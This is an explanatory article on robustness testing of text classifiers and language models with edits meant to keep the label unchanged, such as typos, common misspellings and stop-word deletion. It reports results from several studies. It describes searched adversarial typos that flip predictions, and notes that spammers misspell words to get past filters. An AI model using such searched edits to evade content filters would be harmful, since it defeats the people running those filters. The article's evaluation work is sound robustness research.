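# Testing text classifiers with edits that should not change the label: typos, misspellings, stop words, synonyms and lemmatisation

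## What a label-preserving edit tests

Text classification sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. A spam filter is a text classifier, and so is a program that labels the review "The battery died after two days" as "negative". Named-entity recognition is a related task that finds the names in a text and gives each one a type. In "Marie Curie moved to Paris", it should label "Marie Curie" as a person and "Paris" as a location. An entity span is the run of words that makes up one name, together with its type.

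Researchers evaluate text classifiers on a test set, a collection of texts not used in training. Each text has a gold label, the answer that the dataset records as correct. For example, TREC is a dataset of about 6,000 questions sorted by the kind of answer they call for, and a question in it about the length of Alaska's coastline has the gold label "number: distance".

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) gave that question to RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they had trained further on TREC. The model answered correctly, but its answer changed to "location: state" when two words were misspelled as "lenght" and "caostline". A human reader would have little trouble with the misspellings, and the correct answer is still a distance. The test is based on the idea that a small edit should not change the model's answer if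 it doesn't change the correct one.

Models more recent than those of 2019 still have this weakness. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested recent commercial and open-weight models on widely used benchmarks altered with edits of this sort. According to the summary in *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a paper on an IBM software library of such edits, accuracy fell by up to 12%, and a single kind of edit reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. The model that scores higher on a clean test set can therefore be the more fragile of the two.

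### The formal condition

Write x for a text, f(x) for the label that the model f predicts for it, and T for an edit, so that T(x) is the edited text. (Papers usually call the edit a perturbation.) The edit T is label-preserving for x if the correct label of T(x) is the same as the correct label of x. A robust model should then satisfy

f(T(x)) = f(x).

This condition requires only that the prediction stay the same. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) sets a stricter one, that the prediction for the edited text should equal the gold label y, so that f(T(x)) = y. The two differ when the model misclassifies the original text, because a model that repeats its wrong answer after the edit meets the first condition but not the second.

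*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 comparisons between original and edited texts, run on three large language models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2). In roughly 27% of the comparisons, the two answers had the expected relation, usually equality, but the answer to the original text was wrong.

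Whether an edit is label-preserving depends on the task as well as the text. Deleting "not" from the review "The battery does not last" doesn't affect a classifier's correct label if the task is to sort reviews by topic, since the label is still "electronics". If the task is sentiment classification, the correct label changes from negative to positive. The condition f(T(x)) = f(x) would then pass a model that wrongly predicts "negative" for both versions and fail one that labels both correctly. An edit that makes the gold label incorrect is called an invalid edit.

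In subtler cases, whether an edit preserves the label depends on how finely the labels divide the texts. Cho and colleagues point out that replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings leaves the answer unchanged, whereas replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may raise the sentiment score. That hardly matters if the only labels are positive and negative. But the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of film reviews, also has a version with five labels, where the same swap could change a review's label from "positive" to "very positive".

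Deleting "not" from the battery review reverses its meaning but leaves its topic label unchanged, so an edit can preserve a text's label without preserving its meaning. Preserving meaning is usually the stricter requirement. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction, and they warn that edits researchers assumed to be label-preserving often are not.

### Random edits and searched edits

A tester makes a random edit without looking at the model's output, for example by swapping two letters in a word picked by chance. A program picks a searched edit from many candidates because it changes the model's output. Papers call searched edits adversarial, and synonym swaps are the best-known kind. Random edits are used to estimate how often ordinary noise changes the model's output, while searched edits are used to check whether any small change can, which is a much harder test to pass. Moradi and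 Samwald chose random edits because they regard adversarial ones as worst cases that seldom occur in real use.

Even a little guidance from the model makes a large difference to the score. Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions*, tried a strategy that falls between the two. They used LIME, a tool that ranks the words of a text by how much each contributed to the model's prediction, and aimed their edits at the top of the ranking without checking whether the prediction changed. One of their models was a bidirectional LSTM, a type of neural network older than BERT and its relatives, which labelled 89.5% of short film reviews correctly. Deleting one random word from each review brought that down to 84.7%. Deleting the word that LIME ranked highest brought it down to 77.0%. (Deletion is a crude edit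 for sentiment, and some of those reviews will have lost the word that decided their label.)

### The steps of a test run

The tester first picks texts, usually a dataset's standard test set, because it already has gold labels. To learn how a model handles noise it was not trained on, the tester should use a model trained only on unedited text. For example, Moradi and Samwald trained four models on clean data for each of five tasks and edited only the test sets.

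The next step is to edit the texts, which requires a rule and a severity. The rule defines what changes and where. One of Moradi and Samwald's rules is to delete one letter, other than the first or last, from a random word of at least three letters. Severity is the number of words or characters changed in a text, which they varied from one edit per text to four.

The tester then checks whether the labels are still correct. Moradi and Samwald did not check the texts with typing errors, reasoning that people can still read a text with a few typos. Deleting a word, swapping in a synonym, and adding or removing a negation were more likely to change the correct label, so three annotators checked those texts by hand. They recorded the new label where an edit had changed it, and discarded the text where no label fitted any longer. Each text took about a minute, so they stopped once they had 200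 usable texts per dataset. Other methods of checking take less work but have their own weaknesses.

The tester then runs the model on both versions of every text under identical conditions. For a large language model, that means giving the same instructions each time; Cho and colleagues edited only the text, not the prompt around it. Large language models can also give different answers to the same input. Cho and colleagues took the 99,099 comparisons that had failed and repeated each one nine more times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 62% failed in at least six. A change of answer that appears once may therefore not be caused by the edit. Running the unedited text twice gives a baseline for how often the model changes its answer without an edit.

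Last, the tester compares the two sets of predictions, and here the choice of measure decides what the test can reveal.

### Accuracy, F1, accuracy drop and flips

Accuracy is the share of texts for which the prediction equals the gold label. It works well for text classification and badly for named-entity recognition, where most words belong to no name and a program that marks nothing at all would get most words right. Recognisers therefore get a score built from two others. Precision is the share of the spans marked by the program that are correct, and recall is the share of the gold spans that the program found. F1 combines them:

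F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a news story contains ten names, and the recogniser marks eight spans, six of them correctly. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and F1 is about 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two, and a recogniser cannot get a high score by marking everything or by marking only the one name it is sure of.

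The accuracy drop is accuracy on the original texts minus accuracy on the edited texts, in percentage points. A flip is a change in the model's prediction between the original and the edited text. Because the drop is measured over the whole test set and a flip on a single text, they can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly, and after editing, 60 of those 900 become wrong and 45 of the other 100 become right. The accuracy drop is 1.5 percentage points, although at least 105 predictions have flipped.

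| | Right after editing | Wrong after editing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before editing | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Wrong before editing | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 90.0% to 88.5%, a drop of only 1.5 points, but the edit changed whether the model was right on 105 texts, more than one in ten. It made 60 correct answers wrong and 45 wrong answers correct, and the drop in accuracy reflects only the difference of 15. If the task has more than two labels, some of the 55 texts that were wrong both times may also have moved from one wrong label to another, so the total number of changed predictions is between 105 and 160. The same counts can be used for other scores, such as the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct, which is 840 of 900, or 93.3%.

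Tran reports the results of swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", in the questions of ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, while leaving the answer options unchanged. Overall accuracy stayed almost the same for every model, but around fifty of each model's answers changed, so a reader who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the edit had no effect.

If a misspelling turns a wrong answer into a right one, that should not count in the model's favour, because the model was probably unreliable on both versions of the text. The accuracy drop estimates how much noisy input would reduce accuracy in practice, but it can be a badly misleading measure of stability because these corrected answers offset new errors.

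### Origins in software testing

The method comes from software testing and is older than the models it is now used to test. Software testers usually need a test oracle, a way to tell whether a program's output is correct, but often they have none. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. It is hard to check that the path is the shortest, but if every connection runs both ways, swapping the start and the end must give the same distance. A program that returns two different distances has a fault. The check is not valid for a network with one-way connections, just as deleting "not" is not a valid edit when testing a sentiment classifier.

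Chen and colleagues called the technique metamorphic testing. As Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable*, it is attractive because a tester can state the relation between inputs and outputs once, then apply it to any number of automatically generated cases without paying anyone to label them. Cho and colleagues searched papers going back to 1998 and found none before 2018 that spelled out such relations for a language system.

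Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made the idea familiar to people who build text classifiers. They introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models one ability at a time. One of its three kinds of test is the invariance test, which applies label-preserving edits and checks that the prediction stays the same. The other two use simple examples with known answers, and edits that should push the prediction in a known direction. An invariance test needs no gold labels, so they could run theirs for sentiment on unlabelled tweets to airlines. They counted a failure only when the prediction changed and the model's probability moved by more than 0.1, to avoid counting cases where two labels were already almost equally probable.

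Swapping one character with its neighbour, as in "thakns" for "thanks", changed the predictions of Amazon's commercial sentiment service on 10.4% of tweets and RoBERTa's on 3.8%. On a second task, deciding whether two questions have the same meaning, BERT (a Google language model from 2018) was 91.1% accurate on the ordinary test data, but typos changed its answer on 18.2% of pairs. Without gold labels, these rates don't distinguish right answers that became wrong from wrong answers that became right.

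Later models also fail such tests. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, keyboard typos changed the answers of three large language models in 21% of comparisons across four tasks, some of which had free-form answers that are harder to compare than labels. The researchers read through more than 900 failures from all their kinds of edit and judged about 62% to be genuine. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty edit, such as an automatic misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile.

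## Typos and common misspellings

Typos are the easiest edits to automate, and researchers often apply them without checking the results by hand. Whether this is safe depends on how the program makes the typos. The misspelling "apitpul", for instance, is missing the first letter of "capital" and also has a different ending.

### How programs make typos

Most typo generators use five operations on single characters. The examples below come from the TREC questions that Moradi and Samwald edited.

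| Edit | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Adds a character | "first" → "firsdt" |
| Deletion | Removes a character | "discovered" → "discovred" |
| Replacement | Substitutes a neighbouring key | "Minister" → "Monister" |
| Swapping | Exchanges two adjacent characters | "language" → "lnaguage" |
| Repetition | Doubles a character | "hearts" → "heartts" |

The program picks a word at random and then a position within it. It normally replaces the letter there with one from an adjacent key, because that is where a finger tends to land when it misses. For example, "Minister" becomes "Monister" because o is next to i on an English keyboard.

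Most programs also limit where an edit may fall. The best-known limit leaves the first and last letters of a word unchanged. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, edited only the letters in between, citing psycholinguistic studies in which people understood text with jumbled inner letters as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. A popular internet text, itself written in scrambled words, attributes the same claim to Cambridge University, and Desai and colleagues quote it as evidence. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, note that the attribution is wrong and that the actual research is more guarded, finding that readers tolerate scrambled inner letters but read them less easily.

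Protecting the first letter also blocks some edits that would produce a different word. Adding a letter to the front of "laughter" makes "slaughter", and removing the first letter of "methanol" makes "ethanol". Moradi and Samwald protect both ends of a word when they insert, delete or repeat a character, but their rules for replacing and swapping characters don't include this limit.

Short words are harder to recognise after a typo because they have few other letters. A three-letter word has a single inner letter, and changing it often gives another word, as when "not" becomes "net". To keep sentences readable, Pruthi and colleagues left alone every word under four letters and every stop word (a very common word such as "the" or "of"). Desai and colleagues also skipped stop words, arguing that they add little to a text's meaning and that most models give them little weight, so a typo in one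 would test very little.

Some programs also leave numbers unchanged. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, exclude digits and number words such as "three" and "million". A reader can restore a misspelt word from its remaining letters and its context, but cannot tell from "15 people" that the writer meant 16. Zhao and colleagues concede that the exclusion makes their typos slightly less realistic, but accept this because they want a lower score to reflect typos and not altered quantities.

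A typo in a formula or unit can also change its meaning. Adding one character turns NO (nitric oxide) into N2O (laughing gas). Typing n instead of the neighbouring m turns 5 mg into 5 ng, a millionth of the dose.

These safeguards exclude some of the most common errors. "Teh" for "the" breaks three of the rules, because "the" is a stop word, it has three letters, and the typo changes its last letter. "Lenght" and "strenght" also change the last letter. A tester who applies every safeguard gets fewer invalid edits, but the noise is milder than what people type.

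### Lists of real misspellings and programs that imitate typists

A tester can look up real misspellings instead of inventing them. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) distinguishes natural misspellings, which people made when writing the text, from synthetic ones, which an algorithm generates. It calls misspellings hybrid when a program takes real ones from a list and inserts them into clean text.

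For English, the usual list is Wikipedia's machine-readable list of common misspellings, which several software projects have reused. The copy in Android's source code has entries such as "florescent->fluorescent", and a copy once kept in the Chromium browser's code ran to 4,020 lines. The list is meant for correcting text, so a tester has to reverse it, replacing a correctly spelled word with one of its listed misspellings, of which "restaurant" has seven.

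A list of common misspellings includes errors people make because they don't know the correct spelling, as well as typing slips. A program that only replaces letters with neighbouring keys would never produce "seperate" or "grammer", for example. But the list covers a limited set of words, and a text that contains none of them cannot be edited this way. Some of the misspellings are also real words, such as "loosing" for "losing", "toke" for "took" and "indite" for "indict".

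Zhao and colleagues instead built MulTypo, a generator that imitates typing in twelve languages. The tester sets a typo rate, such as 10% of the words. The program picks words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. After each typo it halves that word's weight, which spreads the errors out. Within a word, it puts typos more often in later positions, because earlier research found more errors towards the middle and end.

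Each edit is an insertion, deletion, replacement or swap. Replacements come from neighbouring keys on the language's keyboard layout. MulTypo swaps two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands, since swaps often happen when the hands mistime their keystrokes.

To test whether MulTypo's typos looked human, Zhao and colleagues showed people 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a program that used the same operations without taking account of the keyboard layout. English readers judged an average of 10.0 of the MulTypo sentences natural, against 4.8 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in all twelve languages except Arabic.

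There are many ways to make a typo, so two studies that report results for "typos" may have tested quite different things, as Tran complains. The IBM library has one edit for simple character-level errors and another that mixes keyboard slips with common misspellings, phonetic errors and missing spaces.

### What a typo does to a model's input

Most current language models take text as subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's tokeniser goes through a word from left to right and at each point takes the longest piece in its vocabulary. If a small vocabulary contains "length", "len" and "ght", the correct spelling "length" is a single token, but the misspelling "lenght" is split into "len" and "ght".

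| The model takes in | "length" | "lenght" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | length | unknown word |
| Subword tokens | length | len + ght |
| Characters | l, e, n, g, t, h | l, e, n, g, h, t |

A reader can see that "lenght" is "length" with two letters swapped, but the subword model gets two tokens, "len" and "ght", and has not learned to connect either with measurement. In its training data, "len" may have appeared mostly as a man's name and "ght" as the end of "night" and "right". The surrounding words can still indicate the right meaning, but the model has lost the most direct evidence for it.

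Word-level models have one disadvantage with misspellings, because they replace every word outside their vocabulary with the same "unknown" marker. A character-level model keeps most of the evidence, since "lenght" and "length" share their first four letters.

Moradi and Samwald came close to isolating the effect of tokens by changing the case of a word, as in "OCTOPUS" for "octopus", which leaves the spelling intact and gives a reader no trouble. Their version of BERT distinguishes capitals from small letters, so the tokens can change completely. Its score on TREC fell from 90.4 to 78.3, about as much as with a typo. Extra tokens don't fully explain such errors, though, because Tran reports wrong answers after swaps of confusable words that left the number of tokens unchanged.

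In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of edits through the layers of a model. They edited 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and ran them through four sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and two small Qwen2.5 models (2024). They then measured how much the text each model generated from the edited passage differed from the text it generated from the clean one, with 0 meaning identical output. For the smallest GPT-2, the difference was 0.51 with neighbouring-key typos at a rate of 5%, and 0.13 with synonyms at the same rate.

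They also measured how well GPT-2 predicted each next token. On clean passages, its uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 50 equally likely tokens. Synonyms raised that number to about 67 and typos to about 370. Some of the increase from typos is trivial, because the measure includes predicting the misspelt tokens themselves, which are unforeseeable.

The comparison also makes synonyms look less harmful relative to typos, because the typo rate applies to characters and the synonym rate to words. If each character has a 5% chance of a typo, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of at least one, so the typo passages had far more damaged words.

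Chan and colleagues compared GPT-2's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, for clean and edited passages. They used centred kernel alignment, which is close to 1 when two sets of activations have the same structure. Of the six edits, typos and random character changes gave the lowest similarity. Shuffling tokens within a stretch of text left similarity comparatively high, even though a shuffled passage is harder for a person to read than one with a few typos.

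Chan and colleagues warn that low similarity after typos or synonyms partly reflects misaligned tokens. The measurement therefore cannot quite support the conclusion that later layers fail to repair the damage from a typo. A typo usually changes the number of tokens, so the tenth token of the edited passage may belong to a different word from the tenth token of the clean one. Chan and colleagues cut all passages to 128 tokens, which makes the sizes match but does not line up the words. Shuffling avoids the problem because it keeps the number of tokens the same.

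### Random typos in text classification

Moradi and Samwald's experiments of 2021 are still among the most detailed on single random typos. They tested BERT and RoBERTa along with XLNet, a similar model from 2019, and ELMo, a 2018 model that builds its representation of each word from characters. They applied one kind of edit at a time to the whole test set. Five repeated training runs gave no significant differences, so they reported the first. The table shows their scores on TREC with at most one edit per question. (They used a version of F1 that equals accuracy when every text has exactly one label.)

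| Model | Unedited | Insertion | Deletion | Replacement | Swapping | Repetition | Common misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4 | 77.4 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 78.8 | 58.4 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 80.8 | 60.5 |
| XLNet | 92.0 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 61.5 |
| ELMo | 84.8 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 61.9 |

Inserting a single character lowered BERT's score by 13 points. The way the program made the typo hardly mattered, since BERT's scores all lie within three points of each other, apart from the score on common misspellings. The test set has only 500 questions, so a score near 77% has a standard error of almost two points, and the order of those columns means little.

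ELMo had the lowest score on clean questions and the highest after an insertion, when it lost only 4.4 points. Moradi and Samwald suggest that its character-based input lets it use the unchanged characters in a misspelled word. Its advantage was smaller for replacement and swapping, where it lost nine or ten points.

Adding more typos did little further harm. Averaged over all the character edits, BERT's score on TREC fell by 15.8 points with one edit per question and by 18.3 points with up to four. If each typo had the same independent chance of causing an error, four would have lowered the score far more. Perhaps some questions are misclassified after a single typo while the rest can withstand several, but the averages cannot confirm this.

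Edits reduce accuracy less on longer texts, because other words can make up for a damaged one. In Desai and colleagues' tests of older models, the largest losses came on film reviews averaging 18 words, where editing eight words, nearly half of an average review, cut accuracy by up to 37.9%. The losses were much smaller on a second set of film reviews, which averaged 233 words.

On sentiment classification, an insertion lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.2% to 77.1%, and a common misspelling lowered it to 62.0%. These results probably come from the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, although Moradi and Samwald describe their film reviews as the five-label version, and the sizes of their training and test sets match it. Models of that generation typically got between 50% and 60% right with five labels, while the BERT model that Pruthi and colleagues trained scored 90.3% with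 two. If the results do come from two labels, the drops are more serious than they would be with five, because the model confused positive with negative and not merely "positive" with "very positive".

### Why common misspellings did more harm

BERT scored 77.4 on TREC with one inserted character and 58.4 with a common misspelling, and all four models show a similar gap. This is hard to explain, because a misspelling common enough for Wikipedia's list is more likely than "firsdt" to appear in a model's training text, and so might be expected to do less harm. Moradi and Samwald do not discuss the cause, but at least four explanations are possible.

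The program may have made more than one change per question, although the setting for these results allows at most one. The rule for misspellings replaces every word that is on the list, and the misspelt question about Alaska's coastline has two errors. But extra edits can hardly explain the 19-point gap by themselves, because the second, third and fourth typos had little additional effect elsewhere.

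The misspelling list may also change more important words. An inserted character can land in any word of three letters or more, whereas the list contains many very common words, including "waht" and "whta" for "what", "wehn" for "when" and "whcih" for "which". In TREC, the question word often determines the label. This would explain the TREC results better than the results on sentiment, where question words matter little and BERT still scored 15 points lower with misspellings than with insertions.

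A third possibility is that the misspelling column covers a different and perhaps harder set of questions, because many texts contain no word on the list and the program may have dropped them. If it kept them unedited, the misspellings must have lowered the score on the edited questions by more than the average suggests.

Finally, listed misspellings may distort words more than a single slip does, and a few turn them into other words. It also isn't certain that all the misspellings tested came from the list. Another published example has "witner" for "winter", which is missing from Android's copy of the list.

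Later evidence does not suggest that real misspellings are generally more harmful than random typos. Zhao and colleagues compared random typos with WikiTypos, a collection of real errors from Wikipedia's edit history, on a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With 10% of words affected, the model scored 57.7% with real errors and 56.3% with random ones. At 70%, the order reversed, with 38.8% for real errors and 40.7% for random ones. To settle this for TREC, someone would have to compare exactly one misspelling per question with a random typo in the same word.

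### Searched typos

Pruthi and colleagues measured the worst case, with a program that tried every permitted edit until the model's answer changed. It could swap, drop or add inner letters or replace them with neighbouring keys. In the notation used earlier, with y for the gold label, the score is

R = average over all texts x of the minimum over all permitted edits T of 1[f(T(x)) = y],

where the bracketed term is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A text therefore counts as correct only if the model labels every edited version of it correctly.

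BERT's accuracy on two-label film reviews fell from 90.3% to 45.8% with one edit per review. A single typo in the inner letters of a word could therefore produce the wrong label for about half of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly. In one example, BERT's label for a review beginning "A triumph, relentless and beautiful" changed from positive to negative when "beautiful" became "beuatiful".

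For two edits, the program kept the single edit that had made the model least confident, then searched the remaining words for a second. These two edits reduced the classifiers' accuracy to the level of random guessing. The program did not try every pair of edits, so the true worst-case accuracy may be even lower.

Models that take in characters or subword tokens did worse in this test than models that take in whole words, which seems to contradict ELMo's good results with random typos. The explanation is that the search can produce more distinct inputs for character and subword models. Pruthi and colleagues measure this as sensitivity, the average share of edited versions that reach the model as distinct inputs.

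"Beautiful" has six possible swaps of adjacent inner letters. A word-level model treats nearly all of the results as the same input, because each is an unknown word, so its sensitivity to those swaps is about 1/6. A character-level model receives six different inputs, so its sensitivity is 1. Adding one inner letter gives the search about two hundred more versions to try. A character-level model may classify most of these versions correctly, and so do well on random typos, but still fail the search because it misclassifies one.

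The same idea helps to explain which defences work. Training BERT on adversarial typos raised its accuracy under searched swaps only from 64.1% to 69.2%. Pruthi and colleagues had more success placing a separate model in front of the classifier to guess the intended word, which raised accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 75%. The most accurate word guessers did not always protect the classifier best, because even a guesser that makes few mistakes gives the search many options if it makes a different mistake for each typo.

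People also search for such misspellings outside research. Pruthi and colleagues note that spammers have long misspelled words in ways that get past filters but that readers still understand.

### Typos in large language models and other languages

Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo to test 18 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They misspelled 10%, 40% or 70% of the words in each test item and left the instructions in the prompt unedited. The tasks included the three-way comparison of sentences, which is a form of text classification, as well as multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and translation.

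Misspellings lowered classification scores the least. Qwen's score stayed almost the same with 10% of words misspelt, and the OLMo models, trained mostly on English, lost less than ten points even at 70%. On school mathematics, Qwen's score fell from about 40% to about 27% at the highest misspelling rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model can often infer enough of a misspelt sentence's meaning to classify it, but that errors do more harm when the answer takes several steps of reasoning.

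Part of that contrast may come from the scoring. With three labels, guessing scores about 33%, so a classification score has less room to fall than a mathematics score, where guessing scores almost zero. In the four-language comparison with WikiTypos, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's classification score fell from 55.8% with 10% of words misspelt to 43.2% with 70%, losing more than half of its margin over guessing. Its mathematics score fell from 53.8% to 38.8%, a loss of just over a quarter. Classification may therefore be no more robust than mathematics at high typo rates.

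Larger models lost less of their score to typos in two of the three families. With 10% typos, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. The OLMo models showed a similar trend, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, raised scores on clean text but left the models about as sensitive to typos as before. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not make them less sensitive either.

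The effect also varied by language. The table gives the share of the clean score that each family lost with 10% typos, averaged over tasks. A minus sign means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
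| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amount of training data and to the script, with languages in the Latin alphabet generally doing better. The figures fit this explanation only loosely. Russian has plenty of training data, but its scores still fell sharply in two model families, and Qwen's scores fell more in English than in Russian. Each language's average also covers a slightly different set of tasks. Typos are unlikely to have made Gemma better at English, so its small gain there gives a rough idea of how much these averages vary by chance.

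All 18 models are small beside the leading commercial systems of 2026, some of which *Brittlebench* covers in its own typo tests.

### When a typo changes the label

A typo is most likely to invalidate a test when it produces another real word, because the sentence still reads well and gives neither a reader nor a model any sign of the error.

| Edit | Original | Edited | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
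| Replacement by any letter | "The app is not working" | "The app is now working" | A complaint becomes good news |
| Insertion | "an immoral film" | "an immortal film" | Criticism becomes praise |
| Replacement by any letter | "high in nitrate" | "high in nitrite" | The text names another chemical |
| Swapping | "Manchester United won" | "Manchester Untied won" | A reader still understands |

The usual safeguards prevent only some of these edits. Skipping short words keeps "not" from becoming "now", and so does drawing replacements from neighbouring keys, because t and w are far apart. But "immoral", with seven letters, is too long to be skipped, and inserting a t to make "immortal" leaves its first and last letters unchanged. Swapping two inner letters turns "United" into "untied", and even MulTypo's stricter rule allows this because a touch typist types i and t with different hands.

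In their study of scrambled words, Sperduti and Moreo estimated how often rearranging a word's inner letters can produce another word. They searched the British National Corpus for words that have the same first and last letters and the same inner letters in a different order, such as "form" and "from" or "salt" and "slat". They found 1,372, about 0.12% of the distinct words in the corpus.

That count makes the problem look rarer than it is, because some of these words are very common. They occur 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in total, in a corpus of roughly 100 million words, which is one word in forty. The count also excludes collisions caused by adding, dropping or replacing a letter, such as "immoral" and "immortal".

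Context usually shows which word the writer meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid each such word in its sentence and compared the probabilities that BERT gave to the candidates. The right word got the highest probability in 96.6% of about 2.55 million sentences. "Form" and "from" are easy to tell apart because one is usually a noun and the other a preposition, so they rarely fit the same gap. Context doesn't help when both words fit, as "not" and "now" often do. The rest of each sentence was free of errors, whereas a heavily edited text would have errors there too.

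Edits to numbers and technical terms cause problems for a similar reason. "Nitrate" and "nitrite" appear in the same kinds of sentences, and almost any number could replace another without looking out of place. A general reader may not notice the change, so someone who knows the subject needs to check these edits.

A tester can catch many of these cases by looking up each edited word in a dictionary and rejecting the edit if the word exists. This removes "immortal" and "untied" and keeps harmless errors such as "immroal". But it also removes the common mistake of writing one real word in place of another, which a basic spelling checker misses. Desai and colleagues include such mistakes on purpose, replacing "brake" with "break" and "their" with "there", and consider them most likely in text from speech recognition. Tran's library treats these swaps as a separate edit, so a tester can score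 them apart from ordinary typos and read the edited texts before trusting their labels.

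## Inserting and deleting stop words

Desai and colleagues left stop words out of their typo tests because they thought such words add little to a text's meaning. If so, a program should be able to delete words like "the" and "of", or insert a few more, without changing the correct label. That depends on which words are on the stop word list and on what the labels record.

### Where the lists come from

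Stop-word lists date from the early days of computerised search. Hans Peter Luhn, a researcher at IBM, argued in the late 1950s that the most useful words for telling documents apart are neither very common nor very rare. Leaving out the most common words also shrank document files by 30% to 50%, which mattered when storage was expensive. Dickinson points out in *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026) that neither argument concerned the accuracy of a classifier. Search engines have largely stopped using the lists, but software for preparing texts for classification still includes them.

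People usually compile stop word lists by ranking the words in a large collection of texts by frequency and then editing the ranking by hand, so the lists vary a great deal. A textbook chapter, *Stop words*, compares an English list of 175 words from Snowball, a project that publishes language-processing software, with lists of 571 and 1,298 words. The 571-word list comes from SMART, a search system Cornell University developed in the 1960s. It includes "he's" but not "she's", probably because the texts used to compile it were more often about men.

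*Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages* (Nothman, Qin and Yurchak, 2018) compared 52 English stop word lists, which ranged from 24 to 988 words. The lists contained 2,066 distinct words, of which only 64 were on more than 80% of the lists and 807 were on just one. The list in scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, had "has" but not "does", and until 2011 it included "computer". Its maintainers could not explain how it was built. Two studies that both report deleting "stop words" may therefore have deleted quite different words.

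### Negations and question words on the lists

One of the most widely used lists comes with NLTK, a Python library for processing text. The NLTK handbook describes stop words as frequent words with little content, whose presence does not distinguish one text from another. Yet NLTK's English list includes "no", "nor" and "not", and also "who", "where", "when", "what", "which", "why" and "how". A programmer named Parkar asked on Stack Overflow how to remove NLTK's stop words but keep "and", "or" and "not".

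Snowball's *An English stop word list* has the same negations and question words. About 21 of its entries, or one in eight, are negations, including contractions such as "isn't" and "couldn't". The list leaves out "will", "can" and "may" because they can also mean a legal document, a tin and a month. It includes "us", with a note advising care because in capitals it may mean the United States.

Leaving "not" on the stop word list makes sense for search. A search for the governors of Alaska returns much the same pages with or without "who was the" in the query. Deleting stop words usually doesn't change a text's topic label either, but a single function word (a grammatical word such as "not", "who" or "of") can decide a text's sentiment or a question's type.

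### How programs delete stop words

The program splits the text into words, looks up each one in the list and deletes all or some of the matches. The tool in InSynth's *Text Perturbators*, for example, deletes randomly chosen stop words at a rate the tester sets. One of its sample outputs is "This one best movies I've ever seen", which is missing "is", "of" and "the" but is still clearly positive.

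The table shows how four short texts change when a program deletes every word on NLTK's stop word list, and when it keeps negations, question words and logical words such as "and", "or" and "if".

| Original | Every listed word deleted | Exceptions kept |
|---|---|---|
| "The film is not good" | "film good" | "film not good" |
| "The film isn't good" | "film n't good" | "film n't good" |
| "Who was the first governor of Alaska?" | "first governor Alaska?" | "Who first governor Alaska?" |
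| "Shares are down" | "Shares" | "Shares" |

In the first example, the edit is invalid for sentiment classification, because the correct label changes from negative to positive.

Deleting stop words can remove the negation from "is not" but leave it in "isn't". NLTK's usual tokeniser splits "isn't" into "is" and "n't", and Nothman and colleagues found "n't" on only one of their 52 stop word lists. Whether the same deletion rule is valid for a review can therefore depend on whether the writer used a contraction.

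The question "Who was the first governor of Alaska?" should have the label "human". After the stop words are deleted, a reader might still guess that the answer is a person, but "When was the first governor of Alaska?" would leave exactly the same words. Deleting "Who" removes the evidence for the label without adding evidence for another, so a reader can no longer label the text with any confidence.

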